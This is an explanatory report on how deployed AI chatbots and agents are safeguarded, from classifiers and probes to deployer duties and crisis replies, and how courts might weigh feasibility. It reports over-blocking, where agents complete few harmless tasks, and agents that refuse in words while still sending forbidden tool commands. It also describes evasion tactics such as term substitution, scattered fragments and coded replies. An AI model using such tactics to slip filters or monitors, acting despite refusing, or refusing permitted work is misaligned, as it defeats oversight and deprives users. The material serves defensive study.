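# Operational safeguards in deployed AI services and how courts may judge them

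## How a deployed AI service works and where its safeguards act

An AI chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude consists of a language model, which generates text in response to what a user writes, and more ordinary software that signs users in, assembles the text the model receives, delivers the answer and keeps records. Some services also let the model work as an agent, which means it can browse the web, run code or operate other programs on the user's behalf. Companies put controls at nearly every step because some users ask for help with weapons or fraud, and others are children or people in crisis. A guardrail is any control around a deployed model that blocks, changes or redirects a request or a reply. Many guardrails depend on a classifier, which is a model, usually smaller than the main one, that scores text, images or account activity for a particular kind of harm or trait.

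Injured people, or the families of people who have died, usually sue in negligence (careless conduct) or product liability (a defective product). The legal tests differ, but both raise the question of what safeguards the company could feasibly have put in place at the time, and what burden they would have placed on the service and its other users. Answering that requires knowing where in the system a control can act, which company operates that part, and how often such a control makes mistakes.

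### The path of one message

Suppose someone asks a consumer chatbot how many painkillers it takes to damage the liver. The person asking might be a nursing student, a parent who has just found an open bottle, or someone thinking of suicide. All three could use the same words, so telling them apart depends largely on what other information the service has.

Some of the information a service uses comes from the account, before the message arrives. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. Its inputs include the user's stated age, the age of the account, the times of day when the user is active and patterns of use. When the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT defaults to the more protective settings, which an adult can have removed by passing a selfie check. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for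 Teens* (2026), the service now automatically places users in a separate teen version if it estimates that they are under 18 or if they give an age of 13 to 17. An account signal can therefore determine which rules apply to later messages, but it doesn't show what the person will ask, and it can be wrong. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, pointed out that the public does not know how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or who gave a false age.

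The service then assembles the model's input by placing a system prompt before the user's words. The system prompt is a block of instructions that the company writes and the user normally does not see. It can set the tone, rule out topics or tell the model how to respond when a user mentions self-harm. It can also change in the middle of a conversation. For example, Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a system that adds instructions to the prompt to steer the reply when a classifier detects that a user seems to be trying to generate spam or malware. A model may follow any of these instructions imperfectly.

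At about the same time, an input check examines the request itself. Classifiers score the text, and the service can compare a digital fingerprint, or hash, of an uploaded image with databases of known child sexual abuse material. The check can let the request through, block it or redirect it. For example, when the service blocks some cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026, it notifies the user and passes the request to a less capable model, as Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

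An input check that receives only the latest message will do badly on the painkiller question, because the alarming part may be something the user wrote an hour earlier, or last week. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges that some risks become clear only over a long conversation or several of them. The company has since built a system called safety context, which combines safety signals from different conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its flagship model of September 2026, includes tests of the model with this system.

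Next the model writes its answer, based on its training and as much of the conversation as the service passes along. It might give the medical facts without the detail that would help someone act on them, ask whether the user is safe, and supply a helpline number. It might also fail, for example when users write jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training. OpenAI measured Astra's resistance to a fixed set of jailbreaks with the production safeguards switched off. Astra refused 98.3% of those seeking help with severe violence and 91.5% of those about cyberattacks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 48.3% and 59.0%. The attacks were deliberately hard, so these figures don't measure how often either model fails in ordinary traffic, but they do show how much a company would be relying on the model's training if it ran the model without other safeguards.

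Unlike earlier checks, an output check can judge the answer itself. A question that looked dangerous may have received a harmless reply, and one that looked harmless may have received a dangerous reply. For biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, OpenAI uses a fast classifier to pick out relevant content and a slower reasoning model to decide whether to block the response. Chatbots usually stream their replies, showing the first words while the model is still producing the rest, so a late check may stop only the later part. In some higher-risk uses, OpenAI pauses the stream while a second check runs. Voice leaves even less time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the system can steer or interrupt the speech, play a spoken safety message, put support resources on the screen or end the call. With agents, the check has to catch actions. OpenAI's monitor for agents that exceed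 their instructions runs alongside the work and can halt it, but the company acknowledges that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes.

No safeguard can take back a reply once it has reached the user. After that, the company can only act on the log, which is its record of the exchange. OpenAI has agreements with some business customers to retain no data, and in those cases it cannot always explain in detail why it stopped a conversation. Some requests also arrive without a lasting conversation identifier. OpenAI's agent monitor can raise an alert on such a request but cannot connect it with the requests before and after it.

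Where logs exist, later review has more context than any other stage. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together to find conduct that looks wrong only in aggregate, such as an automated influence campaign. At OpenAI, trained staff assess flagged conversations along with the surrounding exchange and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, escalate it or ban the account, and in rare cases the company notifies a parent or the police. For the person who asked about painkillers, this review may come too late to affect the first answer, but it can still affect later ones.

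### Inside the model and around it

Some of these safeguards are in the model and the rest are software that runs around it. Anthropic's June 2026 releases, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, illustrate this distinction because they share an underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

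A model's trained behaviour is stored in its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. To change that behaviour, a company has to collect examples, train the model further and then retest the model as a whole, because correcting one behaviour can disturb others. A company can change its outer safeguards within hours, because a system prompt is text, a blocklist is a file, and the score at which a classifier triggers a block is a single number. An engineer can edit any of these and have the new version apply to the next request.

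Deciding on the right change takes longer. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. On June 30, less than three weeks later, Anthropic announced that it had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic decided on a policy change faster. Two days after the release, it promised to make visible a safeguard that had limited the model's help with building advanced language models without users being told, according to a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026).

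The difference in speed matters a good deal in a dispute about feasibility. A company that learns of a dangerous pattern in its chatbot's replies may reasonably argue that it could not retrain the model by the following week. It will find it harder to argue that it could not change a paragraph in the system prompt by then.

Trained refusals remain useful because they stay with the model wherever it is deployed, including in the products of companies that add no filters of their own. They also fail in different ways from classifiers. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biological topics separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to share weaknesses. Training can also work together with controls outside the model. Astra's training included a second, stricter refusal boundary, which OpenAI can switch on externally for accounts it assesses as higher risk.

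### Developer and deployer

The description so far assumes that one company does everything. Often one company, the developer, makes the model and another, the deployer, offers a service built on it. The deployer's software reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), which carries requests to the developer's computers and brings back replies.

Portola is the deployer of Tolan, a voice companion in the form of an animated character. OpenAI's *How Tolan builds voice-first AI with GPT‑5.1* (2026) reports that more than 200,000 people use it each month. Each time a user speaks, Portola's software builds a new input for the model from a summary of recent messages, a description of the character, memories retrieved from earlier conversations, guidance on tone and live signals from the app. OpenAI's model then generates the response. Portola thus controls the account, the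 instructions and the memory, while OpenAI controls the training and whatever checks it runs on API traffic. The article discusses speed and personality but not safety filters, though OpenAI's general rules show how it divides the work with customers like Portola.

OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk, according to its developer documentation. If a deployer's requests repeatedly reach the high risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning. If those requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, it cuts off the deployer's access to the model. If the deployer attaches a safety identifier, a scrambled code that stands for one end user, OpenAI can instead delay that user's replies for extra checks or block the user. OpenAI recommends these identifiers but does not require them. Without them, it may be unable to tell one persistent offender from thousands of ordinary customers.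 The identifiers do not reveal who the user is, and OpenAI depends on the deployer to stop a blocked user from opening a new account.

OpenAI currently gives suspicious biological or chemical activity as its ground for restricting individual identifiers. That does little for a companion app, where the more likely problem is a lonely or suicidal user whose state worsens over months. Portola, the deployer, is much better placed to notice this because it has the stored memories and account history, while OpenAI receives a series of requests. Portola is also better placed to notice a user's age, because OpenAI's age prediction covers ChatGPT's consumer plans and not other companies' apps.

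OpenAI's rules explicitly put much of this burden on the deployer. Its *Under 18 API Guidance* requires organisations that serve minors to take reasonable steps to keep content safe and age-appropriate. It suggests content filters, monitoring with a route for escalating high-risk interactions, and age assurance (any method of establishing a user's age) where the law or the product calls for it. The deployer alone is responsible for legal compliance, though OpenAI reserves the right to audit the deployer and suspend its access. Anthropic advises its API customers to consider requiring accounts, and to warn, slow down or suspend users who repeatedly break the rules.

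It is doubtful how well this works in practice. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reports that in November 2025 OpenAI suspended FoloToy, the Singapore company behind an AI teddy bear named Kumma, after the consumer group PIRG reported that the toy had explained how to find and light matches and had talked at length about sex. By the end of that month, the bear was back on sale, and Futurism had found OpenAI's newest models among the options in FoloToy's customer portal. PIRG later tried signing up as a new developer with five providers. According to Futurism, only Anthropic asked what the product was for and whether minors would use it, while OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked no substantive questions. Although the duties exist, enforcement in the Kumma case began only after an outside group tested the toy.

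### Counting the errors

Every check on the path makes two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a harmless case that the check flags, and a false negative is a harmful case that it misses. How much either matters depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful.

In Astra's safety testing, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio sent the safeguarded model a mix of dangerous and benign biology requests. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. The table applies those rates to 1,000 messages, counting a refusal as a flag and assuming a base rate of 1%, chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple.

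| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 2 (false negatives) | 10 |
| Harmless | 47 (false positives) | 943 | 990 |
| Total | 55 | 945 | 1,000 |

The check catches eight out of ten harmful messages, but most of the messages it flags are harmless. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful, is 8 out of 55, or about 15%. If only one message in 1,000 were harmful, the same error rates would give a precision below 2%. A company can therefore truthfully report that its filter passes 95% of harmless messages even when its reviewers spend nearly all their time on ones that were wrongly flagged.

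Operators usually trade one error for the other by moving the threshold, the score above which a classifier's output triggers an action. With a lower threshold, the classifier misses fewer harmful messages but flags more harmless ones. SecureBio's figures for the older GPT-5.6 Sol illustrate this trade-off, although they compare two systems rather than two settings of one system. Sol refused only 66.2% of the dangerous requests but allowed 99% of the benign ones. In the same 1,000 messages, it would have missed three harmful ones instead of two and produced about 10 false positives instead of 47.

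With Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately set its cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably benign, a zone it calls a safety margin. It went further in biology. Anthropic later wrote that it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, accepting a high number of false positives because misuse could be catastrophic. A biologist whose query was blocked got an answer from a weaker model, which is an irritation. If the same flag had led to a closed account or a police visit, the company would have needed far better precision before acting on it.

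## Setting up filters that block harmful requests and replies

A company setting up a filter first writes a policy on what the filter should block and collects examples to test it on. An engineer can change a classifier's threshold in minutes, but without the policy and test cases the company has little basis for choosing one. The company then chooses a type of filter, sets the threshold, runs the filter on live traffic without blocking anything, turns on blocking, and keeps adjusting the filter afterwards.

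Uber's *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) is one of the fuller published accounts of how to set up such filters. It describes a filter that checks each request before it reaches the company's customer-facing agents and each reply before it reaches the customer. Anthropic has published more than Uber about how well its filters withstand skilled attackers.

### Writing the policy

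A policy has to be precise enough that two people applying it to the same message would usually agree. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of a rule that allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Anthropic calls its list of allowed and disallowed content a constitution. With Claude's help, it turned the list into a large set of invented requests and replies, translated them, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and trained its classifiers on the result. One ambiguous line in the policy can therefore produce many mislabelled training examples.

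For some newer filters, the company writes the policy as a prompt instead of training the filter, and a language model applies the policy to each message. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made policies of this kind for gpt-oss-safeguard, a safety model that anyone can download. Uber's filter works in much the same way, so the company can change what it blocks by editing the prompt.

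A filter's policy can list what to block, what to allow, or both. Pal and colleagues compared these options on test messages for email, Slack, banking and travel assistants. With only a list of forbidden requests, the filter caught 87.2% of attacks but just 14.5% of requests outside the assistant's job, such as a hotel booking sent to a banking assistant. With only a list of permitted requests, revised once after a study of its errors, it caught 97.0% of attacks and 93.5% of requests outside the assistant's job, and wrongly blocked 3.6% of legitimate messages. Using both lists cut the misses from 4.7% to 2.0% of everything the filter should have stopped, but raised wrongful blocks to 8.2%. Pal and colleagues preferred the permitted list alone, but a company could reasonably use both lists where a missed request could do more harm than it would in travel booking.

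A general chatbot such as ChatGPT doesn't really have this choice, because nobody can list everything that people may properly ask it. Its filters have to work from descriptions of harm, and the hard cases are those near the boundary between harmful and acceptable content.

The policy also determines what counts as an error. Some of Uber's test messages combined a proper request with an improper one, and the filter blocked 92.2% of them. The filter's false positive rate is 17.1% if the policy allows such messages and 3.6% if it prohibits them, even though the filter's decisions are the same. Anyone who relies on a reported error rate, including an expert witness, needs to see the policy used to calculate it.

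### Building the test sets

Uber tests each new version of a policy on three collections of messages: clear cases that it should never get wrong, attacks and difficult borderline cases, and samples of live traffic. A version has to meet preset targets on all three. Uber keeps the examples that prompted a change out of the final test, because they can't also serve as evidence that the change works. Near-duplicates and variants of one attack are kept together, either all in the final test or all out of it. Otherwise a filter that had only memorised one attack would appear to recognise the whole class.

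Live traffic is unlabeled, so Uber has a stronger model label samples of it without access to the filter's decisions. People then review the cases where the two disagree and some where they agree, since both can make the same mistake.

Harmless training examples need as much care as harmful ones. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Sangfor extends its filter to new kinds of harm, such as help with gambling. The harmless training examples included requests for material that discourages gambling. Without them, the filter could have scored well just by flagging every request about gambling.

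The number of harmful examples a company has limits how low a miss rate it can claim. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, tried to calibrate 23 models as judges of dangerous requests to agents, aiming to miss at most 5%. For every model, the only threshold that satisfied the procedure was one that blocked everything. This is weak evidence about the models, because Ray had only 35 harmful examples and used half of them at a time to set the threshold. The procedure adds one miss to the number observed, so even a threshold with no misses is counted as missing one in 18 or 19, which is above 5%. To claim with the usual 95% confidence that a filter misses fewer than 1% of harmful requests, a company needs about 300 harmful examples and no misses among them.

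### Choosing the type of filter

Keyword rules are the simplest filters. They cost almost nothing to run, and an engineer can tell exactly why one blocked a message. But they also block harmless requests. A rule that blocks the word "mustard" to catch questions about mustard gas also blocks cooking questions, and a rule that blocks painkiller names stops nursing students and worried parents as well as people at risk. Keyword rules are also easy to evade. Replacing a dangerous term with an innocent one was among the most successful tactics even against Anthropic's trained classifiers, which use more information than single words. Keyword rules are better suited to material with a fixed form than to requests people can rephrase.

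General guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, sort chat messages into a fixed list of harms. A small company can install one without collecting training data, though the built-in list may not match its own policy. A company can instead give its policy to an ordinary language model, as Uber does, but the results depend on the model's size. Of the models Uber tried, the smallest approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests, while Qwen3-30B-A3B, the one it chose, approved 99% to 100%.

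The model Uber chose let through 15% of a general set of attacks, while a slower alternative let through 7% and still approved at least 96% of legitimate requests. The slower model typically took 150 milliseconds per check, compared with 95 for the chosen one, and Uber had set a limit of about 100. Uber recorded its reasons alongside these figures, which puts it in a better position to defend the decision than a company that never compared the models.

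An attacker can also get past a filter that scores the request and the reply separately by scattering pieces of a harmful request through harmless material, or by getting the model to answer in coded language that can't be understood without the question. Anthropic redesigned its filters to address this problem.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's first system, from February 2025, used one classifier for requests and another for replies. It cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. An early prototype had withstood more than 3,000 hours of attack by 183 people but refused too many harmless questions to be practical. Anthropic then put an improved version online for a week as a public challenge. On the sixth and seventh days, four participants got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions, one of them using a universal jailbreak,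 a single method that works across the questions.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the earlier pair of classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It scores the request alone, then scores the reply repeatedly as the model writes it, each time with the whole conversation as context. This makes it easier to recognise coded language that would look innocent without the question that set up the code. However, the new classifier needed 50% more computing than the old pair.

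To reduce the cost, they built a cascade, in which a cheap classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to an expensive one. The cheap classifier can afford many false positives because its flag only triggers a closer look. Suppose the expensive classifier costs 1 unit per exchange and the cheap one costs a third of that. If the cheap classifier passes on 10% of traffic, the average cost is

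1/3 + (0.10 × 1) ≈ 0.43 units,

compared with 1 unit for sending everything to the expensive classifier. The cheap classifier accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43, or 77%, so most further savings have to come from there.

The final system replaces the lightweight classifier with a linear probe. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score for harm. Since the model has already computed the activations, the probe needs roughly one twenty-thousandth of the computation of even a small separate classifier. Cunningham and colleagues trained it on scores averaged over 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), so that one odd word would not cause a whole reply to be flagged. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, which brings the average computation to about 0.055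 units, an eighth of the cascade's.

Probes and separate classifiers tend to make different mistakes, so the final system combines their scores for exchanges that the probe passes on to the classifier. But a probe needs access to the model's internals, so a deployer that rents a model through an API generally can't build one. A court asking what was feasible for that deployer would have to take this into account.

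Anthropic paid outsiders to attack each version, a practice known as red-teaming. Participants looked for one method that would extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the top rewards were $25,000 to $35,000. Language models graded each answer against what an unprotected model would supply. An attack counted as a serious failure of the filters if it produced at least half as much detail as the unprotected model on six or more of the questions.

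| System | Serious failures | Attack queries | Failures per 1,000 queries | Relative computing cost | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

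The final system failed once, after the attacker had worked for about 30 hours. All attacks together took an estimated 1,736 hours. No participant found a method that got the system to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model.

These counts are so small that if the final system and the oldest one had the same true failure rate, chance would still produce a gap this large about 15% of the time. The three newer systems, which all score request and reply together, had a combined 8 failures in 993,000 queries, less than half the oldest system's rate. This is better evidence for the exchange design, but still modest. The rows are also not strictly comparable, because for the last two systems Anthropic gave attackers sample questions with grading criteria and replaced half of the eight questions.

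According to a footnote, expert attackers outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. None of the paid participants had done so. A bounty programme in which nobody finds a universal jailbreak therefore shows only what those participants could do under those conditions, and a company would be unwise to call its filter unbreakable on that basis.

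Cunningham and colleagues contrast the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with 0.38% for the 2025 system. This comparison overstates the improvement, because the older figure was an increase in refusals measured on 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant. Their rebuild of the older system refused 0.073% of live traffic, so the like-for-like reduction is about a third. The cascade refused less than the final system does, so the probe's clear benefit was a lower running cost rather than fewer refusals.

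### Setting the threshold

In principle, the right threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, M the cost of letting a harmful request through and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking does less expected damage when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × B, which means when

p > B / (B + M).

If missing a harmful request or reply is four times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the company should block anything with more than a 20% chance of being harmful. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold drops to 1%, and nearly all the requests just above it will be harmless. Anthropic made roughly this trade-off when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Ray's version of the rule adds a term for what happens after a block, since a blocked user may rephrase and a blocked agent may try another route.

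Companies rarely know how much harm each type of error causes, and a classifier's score is often not a true probability, so they tend to fix one error rate and measure the other. Cunningham and colleagues set most of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, and then compared how well each one resisted attack. For the first classifier in the cascade, which uses less compute than the second, they instead chose a threshold that flagged the vast majority of known attacks and accepted that this would send more traffic to the second.

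Moving the threshold cannot make a classifier better at telling harmful from harmless. Ray uses a standard statistical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, to show that for any given information, each miss rate has a lowest possible false positive rate, which combining rules cannot reduce. To do better, the filter needs more information, such as the reply along with the request or the earlier part of the conversation. A company that has already tried every threshold may therefore still have a feasible improvement available.

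Ray also argues that developers should report the error rates at the threshold they use, because a summary score averaged over many thresholds does not show those rates. Other people can check a claim such as "the filter misses at most 5% of harmful requests and blocks at most 10% of harmless ones."

### Running silently, launching and retuning

Uber first runs a new policy in shadow mode, where the filter scores live traffic but its decisions have no effect. Engineers compare these decisions with those of the policy already in force and look into disagreements, since either version could be wrong. Anthropic ran its final system this way through December 2025 and got the 0.05% figure from that trial. The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, so fewer than one in a hundred escalations would have ended in a refusal.

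A silent run reveals false positives much better than misses. Reviewers can read what the filter would have blocked, but the harmful requests it missed are mixed in with millions of ordinary ones. A low block rate is therefore no evidence that the filter catches enough, which is why the attack tests have to continue.

Uber then enforces the policy on a limited share of traffic before activating it fully. A person has to approve every activation, and Uber keeps the previous version ready to restore if something goes wrong.

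Launching can expose faults unrelated to the classifier's judgement. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks, and recommend testing the system end to end. Prompts can also be too long for the filter to check. At Uber, 2.1% of prompts exceed what the guard can process, and the system rejects them before the model runs. Any operator with such a limit has to decide whether to let overlong messages through unchecked or block them. Letting them through gives attackers an obvious way in, while blocking them can wrongly stop more messages than the classifier does.

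A filter starts to go out of date after launch. Sangfor's staff used to spend 40 to 90 hours adapting its filter to each new threat and could handle three or four a month. Its current system looks for groups of at least 30 conversations that differ markedly from the training data, and staff add new jailbreaks they have collected. Once a person confirms a threat, AI models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples, check them and retrain the filter. Ming and colleagues report that this takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, and that the system handled 14 of 15 new threats in two months without staff taking over.

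Sangfor's filter can be updated quickly, which weakens the excuse that even a separate filter takes weeks to update. But the filter is a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, so its update speed doesn't show how fast a company could retrain a large chatbot.

Error rates reported by different companies are hard to compare. Uber reports that in production it wrongly blocks under 1% of legitimate messages and wrongly allows under 2% of those it should block, whereas Anthropic's 0.05% is a share of all traffic, including harmful requests. Uber's error rates are also lower in production than on its own benchmark, where they were 3.6% and 4.7%, probably because ordinary customers send fewer hard cases than benchmark designers include. None of these figures could serve as an industry norm without its definitions and a description of the traffic it was measured on.

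### When the harm is in an action

A filter that works on chat can fail badly on an agent. Harmful tasks often break down into steps that look ordinary one at a time. *AgentHazard* (2026) tested guard models on descriptions of such tasks, presented one step after another. No model detected more than 5% of the tasks from the first step alone. Even with all the steps, the best model, a version of Llama Guard, detected only 27%, and three sizes of another guard model detected 15% to 17%. The largest of those three did no better than the smallest, so the training data, which for guard models is mainly chat, is a likelier cause than model size.

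An agent can also refuse a request in words but still act on it. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports cases in which a model refused in text while sending the forbidden command to a tool in the same exchange. When instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 did this in 211 of the 266 exchanges in which it refused in text. Some of those commands may have been exploratory steps taken before the refusal, but a filter that checked only the text would have passed them all as safe. With open-weight models, *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that 33.6% of harmful tool calls were accompanied by a refusal. Training three of those models to refuse in plain text cut harmful calls by 20 to 62 percentage points, so safety in text carries over to actions partly but unreliably.

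An operator therefore needs to check each proposed action before it runs. Pal and colleagues state that Uber's filter does not inspect the steps between request and reply, and they plan to add this. Ray tested such checks on an agent facing instructions that an attacker had planted in its material. A strict check cut successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4% of runs, but it blocked 78% of the agent's actions, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A more lenient check blocked 12% of actions and left the completion rate almost unchanged, but attacks still succeeded in 3.2% of runs, and the drop from 4.7% could be due to chance.

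Blocking also changed what the agent did next. When Ray ran 389 tasks with and without the strict check, 34 attacks succeeded only without it, but five succeeded only with it. A company therefore can't use old logs from an unguarded agent to predict exactly how a guarded one will behave.

Most of these filters can only allow or block. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) proposes a third option, in which the filter asks the user to confirm a doubtful action. This makes sense when an agent is about to send money somewhere the user may not have intended, but it doesn't stop a user who wants the harm done.

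### Over-blocking

Blocking a harmless request can do harm. A parent who has found an open bottle of painkillers needs an answer quickly, and a filter that mistakes the question for a sign of suicidal intent may delay it. The filter has to let enough through for the service to give a useful reply, though how the service should reply when the danger is real is a separate problem.

Companies need to measure how often a system completes harmless tasks as well as how often it does harm, because a system can look safe by doing very little. *SEAM* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, pairs each hazardous task with a harmless twin. All five proprietary systems in the test carried out the harmful action in at most 3.6% of cases. But three of them completed only 24% to 66% of the harmless twins, while the other models in the test, many of which did much more harm, completed at least 92%.

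An average over all traffic can hide the problem too. If Anthropic's 0.05% refusal rate came entirely from a specialist group that sent 1% of the requests, one in twenty of that group's requests would be refused. Some concentration is likely, since Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did. A company should therefore measure false positives separately for people whose ordinary work resembles harmful use, such as toxicologists and security engineers.

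A policy can also cause over-blocking, even if the classifier makes no mistakes. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced new limits on what ChatGPT will tell any user about past mass attacks, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*. ChatGPT will withhold details about the attacks and attackers even if a web search would find them. It will refuse to reconstruct how an attacker proceeded, including which weapons they chose and where the weapons came from, and it will avoid detailed comparisons of how much harm different attacks did. Users can still ask about warning signs and the effects on victims and communities. Teenagers will also face tighter limits on weapons information.

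The limits apply whatever the user's reason for asking. This makes them easier to enforce, because the filter doesn't depend on identifying motives and attackers can't get past it by lying about theirs. But it also refuses historians and journalists along with would-be imitators, and retuning it can't change that. Determined users can find much of the detail elsewhere, so the case for the rule depends on whether a chatbot adds to the danger by assembling and discussing the material.

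OpenAI also plans to let ChatGPT end a chat automatically when someone appears to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. After several such chats, it may pause the account for a time. Fixation shows in a pattern, so the filter has to assess the whole conversation, and it will sometimes wrongly flag a crime novelist or a survivor trying to make sense of an attack. Waiting for several chats protects against error less than it seems to, because a filter that wrongly flags one conversation about a novel will probably flag the next one about the same novel.

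When no threshold keeps both kinds of error acceptably low, a company can also hold the model back. Anthropic did this in November 2026, when its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that it was pausing general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Its existing models remain on sale. The decision is useful evidence about feasibility, because if another company says it had to launch with a weak filter, its critics can now point out that a competitor waited. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. The same delay would be much more expensive for a start-up with a single product and no earlier model to sell.

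## Handling conversations about suicide, delusion and dependence

Blocking a request for help with fraud is usually enough, but a user who writes that they want to die still needs an answer, and a refusal may be the only response they get from anyone that night. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who, before her death, confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Blocking those conversations would have closed the one place where she was talking about the danger, but a chatbot that only listens can make it easier for a user to keep suicidal thoughts secret from other people.

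As with the painkiller question, the danger may be visible only in earlier messages or chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) addresses this problem. A novelist or a suicide-prevention researcher may also write something that looks like a crisis but isn't one. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* (December 2025) treats fiction, research and indirect expressions of distress as a separate, ambiguous group in its tests.

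Blocking suits delusion and dependence even less well. Someone who believes that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts isn't asking for anything forbidden, and the danger is a reply that agrees with them. A dependent user may never send an alarming message. OpenAI looks for signs that a user is attached to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, but much of that damage happens outside the chat.

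### How common these conversations are

OpenAI published estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* on October 27, 2025. The scores describe a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI has since replaced. A reply is "compliant" if it matches OpenAI's written guide to good and bad responses.

| Sign | Users in a week | Messages | Compliant replies, previous GPT-5 | Compliant replies, updated GPT-5 | Drop in undesired replies from GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
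|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% | 97% | 42% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was more than a million people (Zeff, 2025, *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*). The groups overlap, so they can't be added together. OpenAI also warned that small differences in measurement could change the estimates substantially.

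Such low base rates make detection difficult. The 0.05% in the table, which includes implicit signs of suicidal thinking, comes to 500 messages in a million. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will flag 450 messages correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so about 31% of its flags will be right. That is accurate enough to show a helpline number but not to end a chat. A company can therefore run one classifier with several thresholds, with a low one for the helpline and higher ones for more intrusive steps.

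The compliance scores look better than the clinicians' assessments. For psychosis and mania, the automated test shows undesired replies falling from 73% to 8%, a cut of almost 90%, while clinicians found a cut of 39%. The two comparisons use different older models, so the figures needn't match, but the larger one comes from a grader applying the same guide that OpenAI uses to teach the model. A score of 97% means that the model follows that guide closely, not that 97% of clinicians would approve of its replies. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, so in a lawsuit either side could probably find a qualified expert who would have preferred another reply.

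### Choosing a response

Most companies start with a supportive reply and a helpline. SB 243, a California law discussed below, requires operators to publish their procedure, and Anthropic has published one. A classifier on Claude.ai checks for suicidal thoughts, requests for advice on helping someone else, and fiction centred on suicide. When it detects any of these, a banner offers a phone line, a text service or a chat with a trained person, and Claude continues the conversation. Anthropic justifies staying supportive by citing crisis-care approaches that try to reduce isolation, steady the person's emotions and make them feel heard. Setting the threshold low enough to include fiction is sensible, because a novelist can ignore the banner.

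The wording of the reply is harder to get right. In OpenAI's model answer for the user who fears the aircraft, ChatGPT acknowledges the fear, says that no outside force can steal thoughts, offers ways to calm down, suggests a professional or a trusted friend, and then invites the user to keep talking. OpenAI's model answer on emotional reliance also ends with a question, even though it tells the user that they deserve human company. Such an invitation may keep a frightened person talking until they call someone, but it may also strengthen the reliance that OpenAI is trying to reduce.

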